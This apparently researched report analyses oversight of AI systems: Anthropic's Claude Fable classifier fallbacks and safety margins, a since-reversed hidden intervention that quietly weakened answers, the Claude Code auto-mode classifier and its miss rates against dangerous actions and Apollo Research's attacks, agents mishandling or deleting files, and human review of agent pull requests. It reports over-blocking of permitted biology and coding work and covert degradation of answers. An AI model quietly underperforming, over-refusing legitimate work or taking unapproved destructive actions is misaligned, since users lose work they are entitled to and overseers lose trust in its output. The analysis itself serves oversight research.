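Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, looked for changes around the European Parliament elections of June 2024. They used 1.58 billion statements filed by the same eight platforms over eight months to compare the periods before the vote, between the vote and the choice of the Commission's president, and afterwards. Several platforms had described special preparations in their risk reports, and TikTok had created new automatic measures for the elections, but the researchers found no meaningful change in the platforms' reported enforcement patterns. Either the platforms did little that was new, or the structure of the database concealed what they changed. If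 the database concealed it, the database could also fail to show a platform replacing its reviewers.

### Meta's plan

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would hand more content enforcement to AI if the AI consistently outperformed the company's current methods, and that people would still make some decisions. The performance condition is a kind of oversight guarantee, but its strength depends on what "outperform" means.

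Suppose that Meta's current method finds 520 of the 1,000 violations in the earlier invented example of a million posts, and wrongly removes 22 other posts. One new system finds 700 violations but wrongly removes 78 posts. Another finds only 500 but wrongly removes just five. Meta could call either an improvement, depending on whether it cares more about missed harm or mistaken removals. A system could also do better on average but worse on posts in a particular language, such as Maltese.

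The comparison also has to include people. Facebook's reported recall of 52% describes its automated systems, but its current method combines software with human reviewers, so an AI that outperforms the old software may not outperform the combination. Once most of the reviewers have gone, Meta will no longer have the old method to compare with. To check that the AI still outperforms it, the company would have to keep some people judging the same posts independently, including posts that the AI leaves up. Its existing estimates of how often users see forbidden content could help with part of this.

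Outsiders will have trouble following the shift to automation through the European database. Facebook and Instagram sent it 237 million statements in the second half of 2025 and marked none as fully automated. If Meta automated the work of most of its remaining reviewers and kept labelling its decisions the same way, the database would still show no fully automated decisions.

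## Claude Fable requests sent to a weaker model, June to November 2026

Anthropic has published only one overall figure for the controls on Claude Fable, whereas TikTok and Facebook publish new totals every quarter. At the launch on June 9, 2026, the controls sent requests to a weaker model in less than 5% of sessions. Anthropic changed the controls five times over the next five months and mostly described the results as percentage reductions. The share has probably fallen a long way since June, but the figures use different units and starting points. Some of the decline also came from Anthropic permitting more, rather than from its classifiers making fewer mistakes.

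### How a request reaches the weaker model

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Vetted organisations can get Mythos, which has looser controls, and everyone else gets Fable. Anthropic launched Fable with classifiers to detect *distillation* (copying a model by training another one on its answers) and requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it.

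Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version, describes a two-stage cascade for cybersecurity, similar to the one Anthropic built against weapons requests. The first stage is a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The second is a separate language model, which combines the probe's result with its own and decides whether to block.

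After a request is flagged in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, according to Anthropic's help page. If the classifiers flag the tenth request in a session of fifty and the user doesn't switch back, Opus answers 41 requests, although the classifiers flagged only one. Switching back may not help, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request gets no answer.

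The outright block on attempts to extract the model's reasoning came later. In June, requests flagged as distillation also fell back to Opus 4.8.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the *safety margin*. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. Widening the margin works like lowering the threshold for flagging a request. It also limits what attackers gain from finding a small gap in the classifier, because they may only reach requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to do much harm.

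In a separate post on its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. ("Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.) Anthropic expected to block these too, until it had better ways to limit access to people it could trust.
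- Low-risk dual use, such as finding software flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic allows many of these but still blocks "a large fraction", and this category makes up much of the safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing security patches. The classifiers should let these through, though they sometimes don't.

The false positive rate includes every harmless request that is blocked, such as a request to debug a website or a penetration test by a bank's own staff. The classifier blocks the debugging request by mistake, which better training can fix. Anthropic blocks the penetration test on purpose, because a classifier can't tell whether the person asking has permission to attack the system. The bank's staff will stay blocked until Anthropic changes its policy or verifies who they are.

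When Anthropic reports fewer false positives, it can therefore mean that the classifier has become more precise or that the policy now allows more. The users may have changed as well. These are the changes in order:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Published effect | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | – |
| June 11 | Anthropic announces that hidden interventions will become visible fallbacks | None | Policy on telling users |
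| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms in coding, no figure | Classifier flags more harmless requests |
| August 7 | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Looser policy and a more precise classifier |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | Looser policy and a more precise classifier |
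| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Not clear |

### What "under 5% of sessions" meant

Anthropic published the launch figure on the day of the general release, so the data must have come mostly from people with early access to Fable. Their requests may well have differed from those of later users.

The average also hid large differences between kinds of work. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects June results from outside testers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, found that Fable fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus 4.8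 answered the ones Fable refused, but 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Fable must therefore have refused at least 37% of those questions.

This is consistent with the 5% figure, because benchmark questions are much more scientific than ordinary traffic. In June, a molecular biologist would have had a fallback in almost every working session and a novelist almost never, so a modest change in who uses Fable could move the overall share a lot.

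The unit matters too. If each request has the same small chance *p* of a fallback, independently of the others, then in a session of *n* requests

chance of at least one fallback = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each request has a 0.05% chance of a fallback, about 0.5% of 10-request sessions and 4.9% of 100-request sessions have at least one. Conversely, if 5% of sessions have a fallback, the rate per request is about 0.5% for 10-request sessions but only 0.05% for 100-request sessions. Anthropic did not say how long its sessions were, so the launch figure is compatible with per-request fallback rates that differ by a factor of ten.

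The share of sessions with a fallback can also rise when the classifiers and topics stay the same. Suppose that 10% of sessions have 100 requests, the rest have 10, and each request has a 0.05% chance of a fallback. Then 0.9% of sessions have a fallback. If users hand more long jobs to coding agents, so that half of all sessions have 100 requests, the share triples to 2.7%. This mix effect is likely, given that Anthropic advertised Fable for long and complex tasks.

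Real requests are not independent, because people stay on one topic for a while and the classifiers reread the earlier conversation with each request. Fallbacks therefore cluster in certain sessions, and the share of sessions with at least one fallback is lower than the formula gives.

### The interventions that users could not see

The launch included another control that gave users no notice. According to Fable's system card, the model would detect requests aimed at building frontier language models, the most advanced kind, and make its help less effective. Willison (2026), a software developer and widely read blogger, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

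This small share of total traffic could have been a much larger share of requests from the few organisations affected. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent an average amount, Anthropic would have weakened its answers to 30% of their requests. If they used Fable ten times as much as the average customer, the share would have been 3%.

AI researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be ready sooner and be narrower, with very few false positives. It called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff"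 and apologised.

By Anthropic's own reasoning, the visible version probably flags more harmless requests than the hidden one did. It is still clearly better for users, because once they know what has happened, they can rephrase the request or go to another company. A researcher who isn't told that an answer about chip design came out worse may spend days building on it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair trust.

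### Suspension and return

On June 12, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. There were no Fable sessions for almost three weeks, so there was no share to measure during that time.

Fable returned on July 1 with an additional cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic had trained in response to a reported bypass. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. This rate effect was worse for users, since the same ordinary work was now more likely to fall back to a weaker model.

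Many users concluded that the model had got worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside tester soon established that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* mentions a drop of about 10 points since June on one outside benchmark, with the largest losses on tasks about monitoring software. This figure is second-hand and comes from a single test, but the pattern of losses fits what Anthropic had said about the classifier.

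The mix of users probably changed in July as well, because after July 7 people on most subscription plans had to pay for Fable with usage credits. Those who kept using it may have been mainly professionals with long coding jobs, who were the most exposed to the new classifier. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate the effect of this change from the classifier's extra false alarms.

### Fewer biology fallbacks from August

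At launch, Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, including those about symptoms and school biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced on August 7 that a new classifier had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research.

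The new policy permitted a question about a blood test, which the old policy had deliberately restricted. The retrained classifier was also better at telling such a question from one about virus research. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional biologists.

The August post gave 85% as the reduction in all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, in September, gave it as the reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If a quarter of biology fallbacks had concerned professional research that Anthropic still blocks, an 85% cut in the elementary ones would have reduced the total by only 64%. The August wording is more specific about what Anthropic tested.

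Anthropic's own apps and developer platform got the new classifier first, and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow. For a while, two customers using different services could send the same question to the same model and get answers from different models.

### A stronger fallback model

By August, flagged biology requests were going to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Requests about frontier model development now go to Opus 5 too, but flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* shows why. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long biology research projects that worry it most, so it lets Opus 5 answer flagged biology requests. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 has its own classifiers that send risky requests to Opus 4.8, so sending Fable's requests to Opus 5 first would achieve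 little.

Replacing the fallback model changes how much an intervention affects the quality of the user's results, but not the intervened share. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work by AI agents, Anthropic measured scores of 29.0% for Opus 5 and 24.7% for Fable 5 with its safeguards on. The gap is within the margin of error, so a scientist whose work went to Opus 5 may have lost very little.

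A malicious user also gets the stronger fallback model. The protection depends on Opus 5 being too weak to help much with a weapon, and Anthropic has to reassess this each time it upgrades the fallback. If Anthropic misjudged a model, the intervened share could stay steady anyway.

### Fable 5.1 and the wider margin

On September 1, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets the model look for vulnerabilities in source code. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. Anthropic had already made the same change for Opus 5.

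The classifier had improved too. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's, though more than Opus 5's. This is better evidence than a change in live traffic, because all the safeguards were tested on the same requests, so a change of users can't explain the difference. But some of the sessions may have involved work that only the new policy permits, and people who chose the older models may have asked for simpler things than Fable's users do.

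How much each cause contributed is unknown. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 1,000 times a day: 400 times on searches for flaws in source code, 500 times on ordinary coding and 100 times on real attacks. If the new policy permits all 400 searches and the better classifier cuts interventions on ordinary coding to 300, total interventions fall by 60%, and policy accounts for two thirds of the reduction. If the old safeguards instead intervened 100 times on searches and 800 times on ordinary coding, and the same changes eliminate the first and cut the second to 300, the total still falls by 60%, but policy accounts for only a sixth of the reduction.

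The system card also says that Anthropic chose a "wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. This seems to mean wider than the margin for Opus 5, whose safeguards trigger less often. A wide margin is compatible with fewer interventions because the policy had moved the boundary between permitted and prohibited requests. Once Anthropic permitted searches in source code, it no longer needed a margin around them.

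It is also unclear what level the 60% cut is measured from. The announcement compares Fable 5.1 with the "previous safeguards on Fable 5", which could mean the stricter July version. The system card makes a similar comparison with Fable 5 at launch but doesn't give the 60% figure. If the July classifier had raised cybersecurity interventions by half, a 60% cut from July's level would be a 40% cut from June's.

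A cut in interventions per session can also feel smaller than it is, because the share of sessions interrupted can fall by less. Suppose a security engineer switches back to Fable after every fallback, and each request has an independent 2% chance of triggering one. Sessions of 100 requests would average two fallbacks, and 87% would have at least one. A 60% cut would lower the average to 0.8, but 55% of sessions would still be interrupted. For an ordinary programmer with a much lower fallback rate, the share of interrupted sessions would fall by nearly 60%.

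The safeguards still seem to have lowered performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. As paddo points out, the two share the same model, so the safeguards are the obvious explanation for the 5.1-point gap, though chance may account for some of it.

### Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its chatbot, Claude Code and its office assistant Cowork. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, either the classifiers became more precise or the policy allowed more harmless work, but the published figures don't separate the two.

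The reductions were 60% for cybersecurity, 40% for biology and 55% overall. If nearly all blocks concerned these two areas, cybersecurity must have accounted for about three quarters of the blocks under Fable 5.1.

These reductions give a rough estimate of the current level. Biology fallbacks fell by 85% and then by 40%, which leaves 9% of the original number. Cybersecurity fallbacks fell by 60% twice, which leaves 16%. The three-quarters figure implies that the two categories were about equally common before August, so the total has since fallen by about 87%. If fallbacks occurred in close to 5% of sessions at launch, they would now occur in about 0.6%, or 0.9% if the July classifier had doubled cybersecurity fallbacks in between.

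This calculation combines tests on different products and in different units into one series, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It also assumes that Fable's users and their requests stayed the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a price cut from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), which may attract new users with different work.

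### Verified users with looser controls

Some of the people whom the classifiers interrupt most no longer have to use Fable. At launch, only a small group of cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations could use Mythos 5. Anthropic has since developed the Cyber Verification Program, which offers vetted security professionals models with fewer restrictions on defensive work, and the Life Sciences Verification Program, which does the same for biologists. The biologists' version of Mythos 5.1 loosened only the biology controls. By November, organisations in both fields could apply for Mythos 5.2.

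Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, which scans their code for vulnerabilities, without joining the cybersecurity programme. These customers get the looser control without being checked themselves, but the tool they use is restricted.

For a verified biologist, the main trusted control is now a one-time decision about the organisation, rather than a classifier's judgement of each request. This solves the problem of the bank's penetration test, because Anthropic can ask who is testing what. But a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account may get help that Fable would refuse.

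The programmes lower Fable's fallback share even if they change nothing about Fable. Suppose biologists account for 1% of Fable's sessions, and 80% of their sessions have a fallback, compared with 2% of everyone else's. The overall share is then 2.8%. If half of the biologists' sessions move to Mythos, Fable's share falls to 2.4%. It would fall by the same amount if the biologists gave up and took those sessions to a competitor, so a falling share doesn't always mean users are happier.

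### Complaints and Anthropic's reasons

Some of the complaints were about absurd blocks. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that harmless prompts could trigger a fallback on the first turn. The headline's 5% figure covers all fallbacks, not just greetings. Harmless prompts may have triggered fallbacks because the classifiers also read stored memory and files, so a biologist's greeting could arrive with notes about viruses.

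Other complaints concerned money and access to knowledge. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating such capabilities in a few hands slows scientific progress.

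In its defence, Anthropic says that holding Fable back until the classifiers were more precise would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the large majority who never ask about viruses or exploits. It also considered a missed request much worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm gives someone a somewhat worse answer, while one missed request could in the worst case help somebody make a biological weapon. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad but still thought Fable was obviously the best model.

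The later updates support both sides to some extent. Anthropic had promised to narrow the biology block and did so within two months, which makes its claim that the block was temporary quite credible. But if it could remove 85% of biology fallbacks while still catching dangerous research, then most of the people it redirected in June were asking things it later let Fable answer. Whether the extra caution prevented any harm is unknown, because Anthropic did not release a less guarded Fable for comparison.

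The defence is much weaker for the hidden interventions, because the argument for launching early with broad controls works equally well if users can see the controls, as Anthropic conceded.

Businesses also object that Anthropic can change a classifier at any time without changing the model's name, and having fewer false alarms doesn't solve this. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* (seconds0), an outside project, put harmless academic questions to Fable, with Opus 4.8 as a control, but warned that its rates might not hold later. A company that tested Fable in June and found it reliable for debugging could have had a different experience in July.

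### What Anthropic has not published

Anthropic has not published the overall share of sessions with a fallback after any of the updates, the number of requests in a typical session, the size of the July increase, or the number of users who have moved to Mythos. It has given only a ranking of false positive rates. It charges for certain refusals in biology, distillation and frontier model development because these had the lowest false positive rates as of September, so the rate for cybersecurity must have been higher.

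The most important missing number is recall over time. At launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of Anthropic's internal test of harmful cybersecurity requests. These are good results, but neither a fixed test nor the falling number of fallbacks can show whether recall has declined since.

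Anthropic could estimate recall by looking for harmful requests among those its classifiers let through. At launch it began keeping all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and partly to find false positives. But since September, eligible business customers have been able to use Fable without retention, so a search of stored requests would miss theirs.

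## Human approval of coding agents' actions

Anthropic decides which Fable requests go to a weaker model, but users of its coding agent, Claude Code, largely decide how many of the agent's actions a person checks. A *coding agent* is an AI model that can read and edit files, run commands and use the internet to carry out a programming task. In manual mode, Claude Code shows a *permission prompt*, which asks the user to approve or refuse the action, before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. With *full auto-approve*, the agent acts without asking. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, users can change modes mid-session, but should skip all checks only on isolated machines. Changing one setting can therefore cut the share of these actions that a person reviews from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

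### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. The main figures cover all interactive use by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. A turn is the work the agent does from a user's message until it stops.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
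| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and interrupt it when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These changes suggest that the agent needed less help, though staff may also have been watching less closely.

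The comparison has a selection problem. Someone who signed up in late September and reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February must have averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with auto-approve from the start, and they may also be better programmers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people with more expertise in the subject got more work out of the agent per instruction. To separate experience from selection, Anthropic could compare the first 50 sessions of people who later reached 750 with everyone else's first 50.

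Manual approval was also the default at the time, so new users got approval prompts whether they wanted them or not. Part of the rise in auto-approve may just reflect people finding the setting.

Greater use of auto-approve is unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions. It could contribute, because a user who gets a prompt can refuse an action without interrupting anything. But if users interrupted at a fixed rate in each kind of session, and both kinds had equally many turns, moving from 20% to 40% auto-approve would raise interruptions from 5% to 9% only with rates of 21% of turns in auto-approve sessions and 1% in manual ones. That gap seems too wide, so experienced users probably interrupt more within at least one kind of session. They may be watching more actively, as Anthropic thinks, or giving the agent harder tasks.

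An interruption differs from an approval because it comes after the agent has begun to act. It can stop a long, misguided code rewrite partway through, but not a command that deletes a database in half a second. Many interruptions also aren't about danger. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others stopped the agent because they already had what they needed.

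*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check from almost 18,000 sessions whose developers chose to publish their logs. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something didn't work. So these developers were clearly paying attention, mostly to work the agent had already finished. As early adopters working on public code, they may well be more attentive than most.

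Anthropic also counts the agent's own questions as a form of oversight. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues, however, found that agents rarely asked. Because the agent chooses when to ask, its questions can't replace a control meant to catch its mistakes.

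### Simple and complex tasks

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents that businesses had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic had Claude judge from the context whether a person was involved in each call. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

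Approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds. Anthropic also suspects that experienced users give agents a disproportionate share of the complex tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic couldn't see how experienced these users were.

The percentages of calls with human involvement are upper bounds. Anthropic checked Claude's judgements by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but sometimes judged that a person was involved when nobody was. At least 13% of calls on simple tasks and 33% on complex ones therefore had nobody involved. A person can also be involved without approving the particular action. However, a customer's staff may check the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

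Only 0.8% of all the calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls in the sample. The figures for simple and complex tasks don't show whether people were watching those calls.

If businesses give agents more complex work, a mix effect will lower the overall share with a person involved.

### Newcomers and the average

Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Such growth can hide a decline in supervision. Suppose existing users go from auto-approving 30% of their sessions to 40%, while an equal number of new users auto-approve 20%. If everyone is equally active, the average stays at 30%. In the terms of the first section, a rate effect of plus 7.5 points cancels a mix effect of minus 7.5 points. Once growth slows and the new users become as experienced as the others, the average rises to 40%, which may look like a sudden drop in supervision.

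Anthropic didn't publish the average auto-approve rate over time, but the length of turns is consistent with this explanation. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic notes that a stable median is expected when inexperienced users keep joining. After mid-January, as the user base doubled, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Two likely reasons are the arrival of new users and the return of others from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

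### A classifier in place of the user

In March 2026, Anthropic described an alternative to both prompts and full auto-approve. In *auto mode*, a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the order of the checks:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules.
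2. Edits inside the project folder go ahead too, since the user can review and undo them later.
3. Everything else, including most commands, goes to the classifier. It makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it looks again and reasons about the case before deciding.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow a blocked action. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system asks the user to step in.

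Anthropic measured these error rates:

| | Quick decision only | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions by staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the number of dangerous actions missed. The 17% miss rate, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", comes from only 52 cases, or about nine misses, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 17% may also be too low because the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

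In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't given permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

### How good the human approvals were

Anthropic's main argument for auto mode was that people approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on most plans and put the figure at 97%. An approval rate this high is weak evidence of carelessness. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will approve 99.9% of commands. Users also don't approve everything, since they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented to them.

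Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has much better evidence, from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While coding with the agent, each tester saw one permission prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers and the classifier together would have stopped 943, just six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

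The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. People are probably more careful with their company's database, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons, auto mode would look safer than it is.

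Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks to get past the classifier. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### What users gave up and what they got

The effect of auto mode depends on what a user did before. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, a user who skips all checks stops none. A user who stopped them at the testers' rate would stop 136, and auto mode's classifier would stop between 830 and 890. A programmer who reads every command closely and stops 950 would therefore stop fewer after switching to auto mode. Anthropic acknowledged this in its March account, describing auto mode as "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

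Few people seem to have reviewed their agents' actions carefully. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and nearly half of active command-line users had set rules that let the agent run almost any code without a prompt. Auto mode suspends those broad rules, so its classifier now screens many commands that previously ran unchecked. Humans review a smaller share of actions, but the share of risky commands screened by some trusted control may well rise.

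*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of them also among the 80, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. The counts don't show how likely such failures are, because the number of sessions that went well is unknown, but they suggest that both clearer prompts and fewer prompts would help.

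Replacing human approval with a classifier has two less obvious drawbacks. First, a command that gets past the classifier for one user may get past it for many, whereas different people miss different things. Second, some of the 52 cases that Anthropic used to test the classifier came from human refusals. As people review fewer actions by hand, they produce fewer such cases, much as Facebook lost part of its ability to measure mistakes when its reviewers went home.

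Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, since that would add friction without necessarily making anything safer. The experiment with testers supports this. Anthropic prefers the standard that people should be able to monitor the agent and intervene, which is sensible but much harder to verify than a count of approvals.

Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has made a similar exchange with Auto-review, now the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. These figures show that the classifier rarely interrupts people, but not how many dangerous actions it misses.

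### Human review of finished code

People can also check an agent's code after the agent writes it. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, people can review a proposed change, called a *pull request*, before merging it into a project. This review comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database, but it can catch a security hole before anyone uses the code.

Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of coding agents, found that 55.7% of 230 merged agent pull requests from May 7 to June 5, 2026 had a human reviewer, compared with 45.5% of 268 from July 16 to August 14. Both samples cover projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars (user bookmarks).

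The fall is 10.1 percentage points. Treating both as simple random samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.557 × 0.443 / 230 + 0.455 × 0.545 / 268) ≈ 4.5 points

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 19 points. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall, but it could have been tiny or very large. Auto mode can't explain it either, since it became the default only on August 14, the last day of the second sample.

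The mix of agents did change, however. These are the shares with a human reviewer:

| Agent | May–June | July–August |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 70.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Jules | 37.5% | withheld |
| ZCode | not listed | 13.3% |
| Average of the five agents with both figures | 55.9% | 51.7% |

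ZCode, which had very little review, appears only in the second sample. If the five agents with figures for both periods count equally, the drop is about 4 points, so the change in the mix of agents could account for more than half of the 10-point drop. A precise split isn't possible because Amplifying doesn't publish the exact number of pull requests behind each rate. With around 40 relevant pull requests per agent, a drop of 4 points is well within the range of chance.

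Equal weights also poorly represent agent code as a whole, because some agents produce far more of it than others. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) estimates that Claude Code produced 1.6 million public pull requests in one week of October, compared with about 10,600 for Devin. Weighting the five agents by that week's output turns the fall into a rise, from about 38% to 44%, because Claude Code's rate went up. That rise rests on a few dozen Claude Code pull requests in each sample, so the evidence for it is no stronger than the evidence for the fall.

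In the newest sample, from July 30 to August 28, humans approved 44% of 268 merged agent changes. This sample overlaps with the previous one by about two weeks, so it adds little independent evidence. Amplifying still gave the same figure in its December edition, although 44% contradicts the heading above it, that most merged agent work "still passes a human".

### What counts as a review

Amplifying's *Methodology* counts a pull request as human-reviewed only if a person other than its author appears as a reviewer. This probably affects the comparison between agents. A developer who gives an agent a task and checks the result can count as a reviewer if the agent opened the pull request from its own account, but not if it used the developer's account, because the developer is then the author.

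Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that this choice determines whether agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than people's do. They also found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near 14%, the usual rate for human-written ones, by early 2026. This trend is the opposite of Amplifying's, but it covers an earlier period, so review could have increased until early 2026 and then declined.

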